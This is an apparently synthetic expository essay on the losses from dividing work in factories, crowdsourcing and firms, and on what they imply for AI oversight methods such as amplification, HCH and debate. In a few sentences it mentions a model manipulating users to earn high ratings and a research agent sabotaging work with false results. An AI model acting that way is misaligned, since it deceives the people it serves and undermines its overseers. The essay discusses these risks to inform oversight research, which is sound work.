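# Losses from dividing work into small pieces: evidence from factories, crowdsourcing and firms, and its bearing on AI oversight

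## Dividing work among people, and dividing the job of checking AI

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, having workers do them separately, and combining the results. Factories have organised manual work this way since the nineteenth century. Online labour platforms later did the same with clerical jobs that take seconds, and many firms divide whole products among teams that rarely need to speak to each other. Each worker sees little of the whole, and researchers in all three settings have studied what is lost: knowledge of the context, fit between the pieces, the ability to adapt when something changes, and a person responsible for the result.

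Since 2018, AI safety researchers have proposed dividing up the job of checking answers from AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes amplification, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate. Both methods turn one hard judgement into many small ones. Copies of a model differ from employees in many ways, so the evidence from factories and crowdsourcing platforms may apply closely to these methods or hardly at all.

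### Three ways of dividing human work

Scientific management, or Taylorism, is a programme for timing and standardising each step of a job, in which managers do the planning and workers carry out the plan. Frederick Taylor, an American mechanical engineer, introduced parts of it at the Midvale Steel works in Philadelphia in 1882 and 1883 and described it at length in *Shop Management*. It starts with time study, in which an observer splits a job into elementary operations and times each one. The sum of these times is how long the job should take. For machine work, planners read the figures off slide rules, one for each class of machine. At Midvale, men who turned steel tyres for locomotive wheels had been paid one price for all the work on a tyre at a single setting of the machine. Taylor split the turning into several short operations and gave each its own time and price, which varied with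 the amount of metal to remove and the tyre's hardness and diameter.

Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and given to a planning department. In that department, a route clerk plans the path of each piece from machine to machine, so that it is ready when the assemblers need it. Another clerk writes an instruction card, which lists the tools to use, where to start each cut, how deep to go, how fast to run the machine and how long the operation may take. A machinist now deals with eight people, four in the planning room and four in the shop, each with one function, instead of a single gang boss who ran everything.

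Taylor also tied pay to the piece. A plain piece rate pays a fixed sum for each piece, but Taylor preferred a differential rate, which pays more to workers who reach a target. One factory added fifteen per cent to a tyre turner's pay whenever the day's or week's earnings passed a given figure. A machinist in such a shop does not need to know where the part will end up, because the planners have worked out on paper how the pieces fit together before anyone cuts metal.

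Microtask platforms applied the idea to work done on a screen. A microtask takes seconds or minutes, and the person who does it need not know what it is for. The best-known microtask marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who had relied on it as a full-time job. It shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). A "requester" (a company, an organisation or an individual) posted tasks, and workers chose among them and received a payment for each one the requester approved. Amazon called the unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, defined it as "a single, self-contained task", and gave the example of identifying the colour of a car in a photo. Other tasks involved surveys, data collection,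 content moderation and AI training.

The requester split the work and recombined the results. A job that is more than a set of identical tasks needs a workflow, a fixed sequence of subtasks with rules for passing results from one to the next. One person might transcribe a line of handwriting, a second correct it, and a third choose between the two versions. Passing unfinished work from one worker to another is called a handoff. In *The Future of Crowd Work*, Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues (2013) found that most paid crowd work still consisted of small, independent, uniform tasks, which they saw as a new form of Taylorism. In *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*, Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi (2017) placed crowd work in the longer history of piecework, or payment for output instead of time, and described workers who often know little or nothing about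 the wider job.

In a modular organisation, designers first divide the product into components and define the interfaces, which are the specifications that components must meet to fit together. A separate team or an outside firm then builds each component, and may do so however it likes as long as it keeps to the interface. The maker of a keyboard and the maker of a computer, for example, have to agree on the plug and the signals that pass through it, but on very little else. A lead firm puts the components together, or sometimes the customer does, as when plugging in a keyboard. Both depend on the designers having got the interface right.

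The designers of a modular product decide much less than Taylor's planners, who prescribe the depth of every cut, but they have to decide it before the parts exist. Kittur and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of writing an article. The writers need to settle its structure before anyone can write the sections, but the subtasks may change as the work goes on, and if they do, no one can specify them all in advance. A task's interdependence is the degree to which the right way to do one piece depends on how someone does another.

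### Why anyone would divide the checking of AI

Much of the training of AI models relies on human judgement. People show a model how to do a task, or they compare two of its attempts and say which is better. This works as long as people can tell good from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether people can do them or judge the results. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. For others, they can only recognise success. Hardly anyone could control the joints of a simulated robot to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In a third kind of task, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find, even with an explanation.

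Christiano and colleagues describe some tasks of this last sort, such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale". The results of an economic policy can take years to appear, which makes them of little use in training. One easier thing to measure is how satisfied users say they are, but a model that optimises hard for this may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

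Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. One current use is supervising AI research done by AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. It proposes training the agent through debate so that the agent learns to be honest. A supervisor with the time and skill to redo all the research would not need the agent, so checking the research has to take much less effort than doing it.

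Dividing the job of checking AI is one way to make it easier. Many people can check one line of a proof that runs to several thousand pages, even though no one can take in the whole. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states that the aim of debate is to keep breaking the problem down until what remains is "a manageable subtask". The research group Ought took up the general idea under the name factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* asks whether difficult problems can be solved through small contributions from "individual agents who don't know the big picture", a description that also fits workers on Mechanical Turk.

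### Amplification and HCH

Amplification starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. H cannot answer some question Q alone, but H may ask subquestions, and a copy of X answers each of them. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team that consists of H and the copies. The method trains X to answer on its own as the whole team would. It has four parts, which in practice run side by side:

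1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help. A copy of X returns an answer, A₁. H asks another, perhaps in the light of A₁, and continues up to a fixed number of subquestions. H then writes an answer A to the original question.
2. H's time is expensive, so a second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to imitate H: which subquestions to ask, and how to turn the subanswers into an answer.
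3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

The cycle then repeats with the improved X. At the start X answers at random and can't help H, so it can learn only what H is able to answer unaided. After that, H can leave the simple questions to X and manage slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. The team stays a little ahead of X, and X is repeatedly trained to catch up. No one writes down a measure of what makes an answer good. The standard is implicit in how H picks subquestions and weighs the answers, and the weighing usually involves value judgements as well as facts.

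Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. H asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Suppose every question splits into three like this, for five levels. The table follows one branch. The questions at levels 0 to 3 come from their example, and the two below are invented to complete it.

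| Level | Number of questions | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Which of the two designs is better? |
| 1 | 3 | Which is more useful? |
| 2 | 9 | How do they compare in general performance? |
| 3 | 27 | How often will each be out of service, and how common will delays be? |
| 4 | 81 | How often will the vehicles break down? |
| 5 | 243 | How many breakdowns did another city record last year with the same vehicle? |

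The bottom level has 3⁵ = 243 questions, each small enough for a person to settle by looking something up. Above them are 121 questions, each answered by combining the answers to three others. Nobody lays out the whole tree of 364 questions during training. Each pass splits a question only once. When X can answer the questions at level 5, H and X together can answer those at level 4. Once X has learned to answer those, H and X can answer the questions at level 3, and so on to the top. After training, the engineers discard the tree and keep a model that answers the top question directly, possibly by a method unrelated to the tree.

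H may see only a small part of the material, just as H may see only a small part of the tree. If the question concerns a hundred-page design document, H can open small parts of it as needed and pass on subquestions that depend on smaller and smaller parts, down to isolated facts. Amplification is meant to work with very little context, which here means what a worker or model knows about the whole task beyond its own piece.

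HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal that amplification approximates. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines it through a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, without limit. The construction tries to define a good answer. As the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), one model of a good answer is what a person would say after more thought and with more resources, and having copies take subquestions is one way to make "more" precise.

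The definition does not specify where the chain of questions ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. Readers of Christiano's post suggested requiring Hugh to answer whatever he can and otherwise ask only about something smaller than the question he received. Christiano agreed that if the chain need not end, the definition fits a whole class of possible answerers, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones. The transport tree meets the readers' requirement, since every branch stops after five splits. HCH on that tree amounts to 364 copies of one person, each with one question.

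Ought describes a thought experiment with larger numbers. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also experiences only fifteen minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer at once. If each copy then has 100 assistants of its own, 10,100 copies are at work, and none of them has thought for more than fifteen minutes.

### Debate

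Debate needs far less of the tree. In the version that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems, which can be copies of the same model, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner, and one side's win is the other's loss, so each side gains by exposing flaws in what the other says. The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues present as an empirical claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

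In their example of choosing a holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each answers the point that currently decides the matter, without listing everything else that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons a line of argument for a new one loses. Although this would be a poor way for two friends to plan a trip, it suits players who already know the best arguments on both sides, and the training is meant to produce such players.

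In a debate on the transport tree, Alice might claim that design A is better because it is more useful, costs less, and carries no serious risk. Bob needs to dispute only one of these subanswers. He picks usefulness, and Alice must support it with three more subanswers. Bob then picks general performance, delays, and breakdowns in turn, and his fifth choice leads to a single bottom question, the number of breakdowns in another city. The judge looks up the answer. The debate has followed one path of five steps, shown in the right-hand column of the table, and nobody has examined the other 242 bottom questions. With ten levels, there would be 59,049 bottom questions and a path of ten steps.

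Checking one path can replace checking the whole tree because a wrong answer leads to a wrong subanswer at each level. If Alice's top answer is wrong, and her three subanswers would establish it if they were true, then at least one of them is wrong too. An opponent who can identify the wrong subanswer each time can follow the error to the bottom of the tree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 180 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and because these must add up to 180, at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half again. After ten halvings a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's only other task is to check that the counts add up at each step. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have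 lost whichever halves he chose.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, gives a sense of how far this could reach. Suppose that the judge, J, is an algorithm restricted to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If J merely checks an answer and the evidence for it, the method covers the class NP, the problems with solutions that are quick to verify. A debate with perfect play evaluates a longer formula:

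∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … J(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until J rules in her favour on the question q. Irving and colleagues prove that debates of polynomial length settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists can also define PSPACE through recursion to polynomial depth, which is the form amplification takes. Debate and amplification work on the same tree in this exact sense. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because real models do not play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

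Amplification and debate differ in who chooses each subquestion and who answers it. In amplification, H chooses the subquestions, and an independent copy of X with no stake in the final answer responds to them. In debate, Alice has a conclusion to defend, and she answers questions about whichever part of her case her opponent, Bob, chooses to examine. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly describes how the two approaches are related: under factored cognition, a person breaks the task into manageable subtasks, and a debate eventually narrows to one claim that is easy to verify.

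### Four causes of loss

A loss that occurs when people divide work carries over to amplification or debate if its cause does, so it matters why the loss occurred. A machinist at Midvale, a worker on Mechanical Turk and a copy of X all do small pieces of something larger, but that resemblance is too weak to support a prediction about AI. There are four causes to separate, and any of them can produce the same mistake. Suppose that the report on the two transport designs gets the cost of design A wrong.

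The mistake may come from the structure of the task. The cost of a line depends on its route, and the route depends on which districts the line should serve, which someone else is still working out. This interdependence would lead even highly skilled and committed estimators to make mistakes. The remedy is to divide the job differently or leave it whole.

The loss may come from each worker's limited capacity. The estimator had fifteen minutes and two pages of the plans, but a sound estimate takes a day and all the pages. Someone who read faster or knew more about tunnels would have got the estimate right with the job split the same way.

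Workers' own interests can produce the same wrong figure. An estimator paid a fixed sum per estimate earns as much by guessing as by calculating, if no one notices. Kittur and colleagues remark that paying by the task invites this kind of gaming. A worker's career, a quarrel with another department, or a house on the proposed route can also bias an estimate.

Or the problem may be the effort that coordination takes. When somebody corrected the length of a tunnel, telling everyone whose figures depended on it would have taken longer than making the estimates. Kittur and colleagues, drawing on organisation theory, say that coordination consists of matching tasks to people, getting each result to whoever needs it next and in the right order, deciding how to split the job, and managing the subtasks afterwards. Taylor's shop needed clerks to do this work, and a requester on Mechanical Turk had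 to spend time designing the workflow.

One can tell the causes apart by imagining a single change and asking whether the loss would remain. Losses from limited capacity would shrink if workers had more time and knowledge. Losses from interests would disappear if workers had nothing to gain or lose, and losses from coordination would disappear if messages took no time or effort. Some losses have two causes. Interdependence determines how much two estimators need to tell each other, and the effort of sending messages determines how much of that they share, so easier communication can help even when the task is badly divided. Christiano and colleagues reason this way when they argue that copies of a model trained only to solve the problem in front of them don't engage in office politics. If they are right, this rules out losses from interests but leaves the other three causes to examine.

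## What dividing work gains

Whether the losses from dividing work are worth accepting depends on the gains. The most famous figure comes from Taylor, who reported that scientific management nearly quadrupled the weight of iron a labourer could load in a day. Surviving records roughly support the tonnage, but not his account of how he achieved it. Later studies of textile mills, a bank and online workers provide better evidence and find smaller gains.

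### Taylor's pig iron

Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1913), first published in 1911, describes a gang of about 75 men at the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania who carried "pigs", blocks of iron weighing about 92 pounds, up a plank and dropped them into a railway car. Each man loaded an average of 12.5 tons a day, and Taylor concluded that a first-class man ought to load 47 or 48. He picked out a labourer, whom the book calls Schmidt, and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons, and according to Taylor he kept this up for three years.

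Taylor presented the target of 47.5 tons a day as the product of a law of heavy labour. Harada (1977) sets out the arithmetic in *テイラーの「銑鉄運搬作業実験」について* ("On Taylor's pig-iron handling experiment"). According to this law, a man handling 92-pound pigs of iron can be under load for only 42 or 43 per cent of the day, and 42 per cent of a ten-hour day is 252 minutes. At 2,240 pounds to the ton, 47.5 tons is 1,156 pigs, which leaves about 13 seconds for each, just enough to walk the 36 feet from the pile to the car.

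In *Taylor's Pig Tale* (1974), the historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared this story with the records. In Taylor's papers at the Stevens Institute of Technology, they found the original report on the experiment, which James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle wrote for the company in June 1899. As Harada recounts their findings, the target came from a trial on 13 March 1899, not from a law. Gillespie and Wolle had ten of the best men load iron as fast as they could, and the men loaded 16 tons in 14 minutes and were exhausted. Gillespie and Wolle put a man's top speed at 75 tons in a ten-hour day, then took off 40 per cent for rest and unavoidable delays to get 45. Harada notes that 16 tons in 14 minutes is less than 69 tons a day for each man. The same deduction would then have given a target of about 41.

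The company did not select Schmidt scientifically either. The first ten men told to work at its rate of 3.75 cents a ton refused, and the company dismissed them the next day. Seven men from another gang volunteered, but only five turned up and only three came back on the second day. By that afternoon the piecework gang was in effect one man, Henry Noll, who weighed about 135 pounds and became the Schmidt of the book.

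The magazine American Heritage, in *"Vell, Den, I Vas A High-priced Man"*, reprints Taylor's account with a warning that it is "mainly fiction", but the tonnages are broadly accurate. Noll loaded 45.75 tons on his second day and 55 a few days later. In the first half of June he averaged 45.9 tons a day, but his daily total ranged from 30.7 to 68.3, so his pace was much less steady than Taylor described. Another loader, Simon Conrad, averaged 55.1 tons.

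It is much less clear that dividing the work had anything to do with it. Noll was working for piece rates, and the men who could not or would not keep up had left. Gillespie and Wolle had also devised a hook that let one man fix the plank to the car quickly. Under the old method, two men stood in the car and stacked the iron that the others carried up. With only three men left, Gillespie and Wolle gave each man his own car, so the record loads came after they had reduced the division of labour. Harada concludes that the report supports an older reading of Taylor's system as a way of making people work harder.

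### Better management in Indian textile mills

A randomised trial offers firmer evidence on part of Taylor's programme. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to large Indian textile firms and randomly chose which plants would get the full treatment (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at the treated plants helping to carry out their recommendations. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the control plants, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

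Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation that collects such trials, reports that quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4 per cent. Annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting would have cost around $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

Much of what the consultants recommended would have been familiar to Taylor. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* lists measuring defects, machine downtime and inventory, using standard operating procedures, and holding daily factory meetings. Many firms had never heard of the less common practices, and they did not expect the simple ones to raise profits. The trial therefore clearly shows that it pays to measure work, write down how to do it and check the results.

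The trial does not test whether firms gain from dividing a job into smaller operations. Both the treated and control plants already divided their labour, and the researchers did not compare weavers who planned their own work with weavers who followed instruction cards. The trial can't isolate the effect of piece rates either, because the consultants introduced their practices as a package. Bloom and colleagues also found that owners began to delegate more decisions to middle managers, but this moved decisions between levels of management, so it has no bearing on what happens when workers lose the power to make decisions.

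According to Innovation Growth Lab, plants that received only the diagnosis typically did not adopt daily quality meetings, formal monitoring or defined roles and responsibilities. These practices help people with separate jobs coordinate, so some of the 17 per cent probably came from running an existing division of labour better.

### Specialisation and variety at a bank

A firm that splits a job into pieces must also decide whether each worker should stick to one piece. In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, Staats and Gino (2012) studied this choice at Shinsei Bank, a mid-sized Japanese bank that had split home loan processing into small stages. Different stages involved marking the sections of a scanned form, copying figures from an image on one screen into boxes on another, or requesting a credit report. The study covers seventeen stages, 111 workers and 598,393 completed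 tasks between June 2007 and December 2009. A task took 2.74 minutes on average. The bank paid by the hour, with no quotas or bonuses.

Software assigned the work. It usually started people where they had last worked, and moved whoever was free when a queue built up elsewhere. One senior manager said, "When the machines orchestrate the work, the people can just be plugged in." This helped Staats and Gino's study because managers were not giving the more interesting mix of work to their best people. The researchers checked and found no sign that some workers regularly got more variety than others.

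Within a single day, specialising was better. Each earlier repetition of the same task that day cut the time for the next one by about 0.034 per cent, while each earlier task of a different kind cut it by only 0.012 per cent. Workers also slowed down just after switching tasks. Staats and Gino used their fitted model to compare a worker who does the same task a hundred times in a day with one who divides the hundred equally among four stages. By the hundredth task, the specialist has an advantage of 1.4 percentage points.

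Over many days the order reverses, and the difference is much larger. After 10,000 tasks, a worker who had done four stages would be 23 per cent faster than one who had done only one. More experience of one stage helped at first, but the benefit faded, and for the most experienced workers further repetition went with slower work. Boredom could explain this, as could tricks that carry over from one stage to another, but the data can't separate the two explanations. Staats and Gino suggest keeping people on one task during the day and moving them to different tasks on different days.

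The 23 per cent is an estimate from the model, not a measured difference between two groups of workers. The study also covers only speed, since quality at the bank was high and hardly varied. In May 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation at its business school concluded that she had committed academic misconduct (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). Gino maintains her innocence. The bank's own computer system recorded the times used in the study, but independent evidence still matters more than usual here. *A Matter of Balance* (Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan, 2009) examines 88 people who worked on 5,711 maintenance tasks at a firm that maintained software for clients abroad. It found that specialisation raised productivity and that too much variety could get in the way of learning. The paper agrees with Staats and Gino that specialising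 helps, but is more cautious about variety.

Neither study measures the gain from splitting the job into pieces. Every worker at Shinsei, specialised or not, handled one of the seventeen pieces at a time.

### How far to divide

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992) proposed a general rule for how far to go. Specialisation makes people more productive, but specialists have to coordinate, and this becomes more expensive as their number grows. Let n be the number of specialists who share a job, B(n) what each would produce if coordination were free, and C(n) the cost of coordination for each. The team wants to make B(n) − C(n) as large as possible, and it does so at the number n* where

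B′(n*) = C′(n*)

B′ is the extra output from dividing the work slightly further, and C′ is the extra cost of coordination. Further division is worthwhile as long as B′ is larger than C′. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Specialists | Output per person before coordination | Cost of coordination | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
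| 4 | 22 | 7 | 15 |

A third specialist adds 4 to output and 2 to costs, so the team should add one. A fourth adds 2 to output and 3 to costs, so the team should stop at three. If better software halved coordination costs, the fourth would add only 1.5 to costs and would be worth adding. Daily meetings and clear roles in a textile mill may help in the same way, by lowering the cost of coordinating the specialists it already has.

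Workers can also specialise without having to coordinate with a second worker when a machine takes over the other part of the job. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally both scan the shopping and collect payment. In the normal job, a cashier who scanned 1 per cent faster took about 0.66 per cent longer over the payment, which suggests that effort spent on one task made the other harder. Cashiers rotated between the normal job and one without the payment task, and they scanned faster when they only had to scan.

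The rule depends on a good estimate of C. Meetings and clerks' wages are easy to count, but C also includes the losses when one specialist passes a wrong figure to the next, and the time spent tracing the error. A manager who leaves these out will underestimate C and divide the work too far.

### Splitting a task without sharing it out

Splitting can help even when nobody specialises. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, asked 110 online workers to do short jobs both whole and in pieces. Each person worked on one of three kinds of task:

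- Arithmetic (42 people): add up the ten prices on a receipt. In the split version, the screen showed one price at a time, and the participant added it to a running total.
- Sorting (28 people): put seven lines of numbers in order of how many odd numbers each contained. In the split version, the participant compared two lines at a time and a sorting procedure worked out the order.
- Transcription (40 people): type out about 30 seconds of an audiobook of Aesop's fables. In the split version, the clip came in five parts, cut at natural pauses in the speech.

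Each participant did the task four times in random order, whole and split, with and without interruptions. Each interruption was a simple arithmetic problem that blocked the screen until the participant chose the right answer. Eight appeared at random moments, roughly ten seconds apart.

Overall, the split versions took longer. Without interruptions, splitting the receipt task added about 42 seconds, mostly because people had to enter ten running totals instead of one answer. Sorting also took longer, but transcription did not. People given the whole clip already paused it and typed a bit at a time, so splitting it changed little about how they worked.

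Participants made fewer errors with the split versions of all three tasks. In the fitted model, the share of wrong receipt totals fell from about 10 per cent to about 5. That estimate is imprecise on its own, but the combined effect across the three tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps made people write down what they would otherwise have held in their heads. On average, 77 per cent of participants said the split version was easier, and scores on a standard mental workload questionnaire were about 6 to 9 per cent lower with it.

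The evidence on interruptions is weaker. They slowed people working on the undivided receipt but had little effect on how long split tasks took, perhaps because an interruption often fell between two pieces. Across all the tasks, this difference was only marginally significant. Interruptions had no detectable effect on errors in either version.

The same person did all the pieces of a task in this experiment, so it measures the effect of splitting a task without the effect of spreading it over several people, which usually happens at the same time. Somebody transcribing the third part of a fable had already heard the first two. On a microtask platform, the third part might go to someone who does not know that the story is about a fox. Cheng and colleagues' result is good evidence that small, well-defined steps can make work more accurate, at least for jobs that take a minute or two and have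 an obvious way to split them. For checking AI, this gain in accuracy is more useful than a gain in speed. But amplification also spreads the pieces over separate copies of a model, which the experiment did not test.

### The rise and fall of piecework

When the pieces go to different people, each person needs to learn less. Alkhatib and colleagues give the example of George Airy, a nineteenth-century astronomer who needed tables that would let sailors find their position from the stars. The full calculation seemed to require someone with a thorough mathematical education. Airy broke it into steps that young men could do with arithmetic, logarithms and elementary algebra, sent the work out by post and paid for each piece. During the Second World War, employers in engineering and metalworking divided jobs in a similar way. Women had had almost no access to the apprenticeships through which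 men learned these trades, but an employer could quickly train them in one narrow part of the job.

Alkhatib and colleagues report that the share of metal workers on piecework systems rose from 11 per cent in 1938 to 60 per cent in 1942, then fell to 8 per cent by 1961. The first two figures come from research on British engineering and the last from a different author, so they may not describe the same group of workers, and the exact size of the fall is uncertain. In the 1970s, piecework survived mainly in the making of clothes and shoes.

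The economists Robert Hart and Elizabeth Roberts offer several explanations for the decline of piecework. Employers found subtler ways to reward people, such as paying a team for a complex result. Textiles and other manufacturing industries that had relied on piecework moved to other countries. Much of the remaining work had too many aspects to be judged by counting pieces. The industries that moved may have continued to use piecework abroad. The other two explanations suggest that employers came to want things that a count of pieces doesn't measure.

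Employers may have continued to divide work. A firm can pay by the hour and still keep every job narrow, as Shinsei Bank did.

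## Context lost when each worker sees one piece

A clerk at Shinsei Bank could copy a figure from a loan application without knowing whether the bank would grant the loan, because somebody had already worked out what the next stage would need and the screen had a box for each item. Few jobs come with such a complete list, so whoever summarizes the work for the next person has to guess what will matter later. An engineer might tell a colleague that a tunnel will cost 12 million and leave out that the estimate assumes dry ground. When a survey later finds water, the colleague has no reason to doubt the estimate.

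### What a message can carry

A theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything one worker knows that bears on it, and M the message this worker writes for the next. M depends on the answer only by way of C, so the three form a chain:

Y → C → M

The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces a reader's uncertainty about Y. The inequality is

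I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A message can contain all or part of what its writer knew about the answer, but no more. Suppose a city has four possible tram routes, two on each side of a river, and each is equally likely to be the cheapest. The full plans show which one is cheapest, so they carry two bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. A note that gives only the cheapest route's side of the river carries one bit. A colleague who has only the note will pick the wrong route half the time, however long they think about it.

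Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue that a single AI agent should do at least as well as a team with the same budget for reasoning. Write P(C) for the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve from C, and P(M) for the lowest rate from M alone. Then

P(C) ≤ P(M)

The proof is that an agent that has C can write the message M itself, ignore everything else, and answer exactly as the next member of the team would. It would then be wrong as often as the team, and it can do better if something M omits is useful.

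For this result, Tran and Kiela assume that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real readers may not do so. A judge who has read a thousand pages of evidence, for example, knows everything in a good two-page brief but may still decide better from the brief. *PACE* (2026), a paper on when teams of language models help, gives two conditions for the argument to hold in practice: the total amount of reasoning is fixed, and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows.

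Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain bridge. They measured the budget in thinking tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces while reasoning, excluding the question and the final answer. The single agent could use the whole budget in one run. In the main team, a planner split the question into ordered steps. Each worker received an equal share of the budget and passed a message to the next worker, and a final agent wrote the answer. Four other teams divided the work differently. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

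| System | What each worker does | 1,000 thinking tokens | 10,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The whole question | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | One step, then a message to the next worker | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | One subtask | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | The whole question, from one angle | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | The whole question, then criticism of the other's answer | 38.8% | 42.0% |
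| Ensemble | The whole question, independently | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At the larger budget, the three teams whose members all worked on the whole question scored within a point of the single agent, while the two that split the question scored about three and four points below it. Lost context would produce this pattern, although individual results varied. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate scored 45.8 per cent on the harder set of questions and the single agent scored 42.8, a difference too small to be sure of.

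On 1,175 of the harder questions, a single agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 124 cases where the sequential team was wrong, and the team was right in 72 where the single agent was wrong. In the transcripts for 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent also lost correct answers this way, even though it reasoned in one continuous line, but it did so less often, in 9 of the 72.

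An "equal budget" for a team and a single agent can mean several things, and the choice affects which does better. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that Tran and Kiela count only thinking tokens and try to keep the planner and the final agent from adding to the total. Its own method counts every token that any team member writes, including messages. It leaves out the tokens they read, because in a pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, and counting these would mostly have penalised teams for giving the same instructions to several members.

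### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, the group that works on factored cognition, had earlier tried something similar to the sequential team, using people. From September to November 2018 it ran a relay in which programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, made notes in a shared document and began writing code. After ten minutes a second player, who had seen none of this, took over the notes and the code. The relay continued this way until someone computed the right answer, which the website could check.

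The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work, and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem.

Players solved a problem called Prize Strings by quickly building on each other's work. On another problem, the result after 13 attempts was off by only about 0.00000001, which still counted as unsolved. The longest chain, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and took close to seven hours of work. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the error was still there at the end. The program had become too large and complicated for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

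One player later described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took up the entire turn. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a well-defined job that didn't require understanding the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also began to mark their notes with brackets and strikethrough to show newcomers what they could skip, and on at least one problem they spent several turns tidying the document.

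The relay did not measure how much less efficient it was than ordinary programming, because Ought did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone. The players also had no experience of dividing problems in this way, and with practice they might have developed better ways to split problems and leave notes. They spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. Many may have failed simply because nobody continued them.

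The players had every note and every line of code in front of them but lacked the time to take it all in, so the context was lost because of limited capacity. Ten minutes was also an unusually short turn. In *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020), crowd workers who received a written specification for each small piece of a program said they needed 20 to 60 minutes to understand it and write the code, and that pieces of the user interface might take more than an hour.

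### Giving crowd workers the context

Requesters can also give workers the missing context. Researchers have tried this with reading, detective work and writing tasks, and it often helps but has drawbacks.

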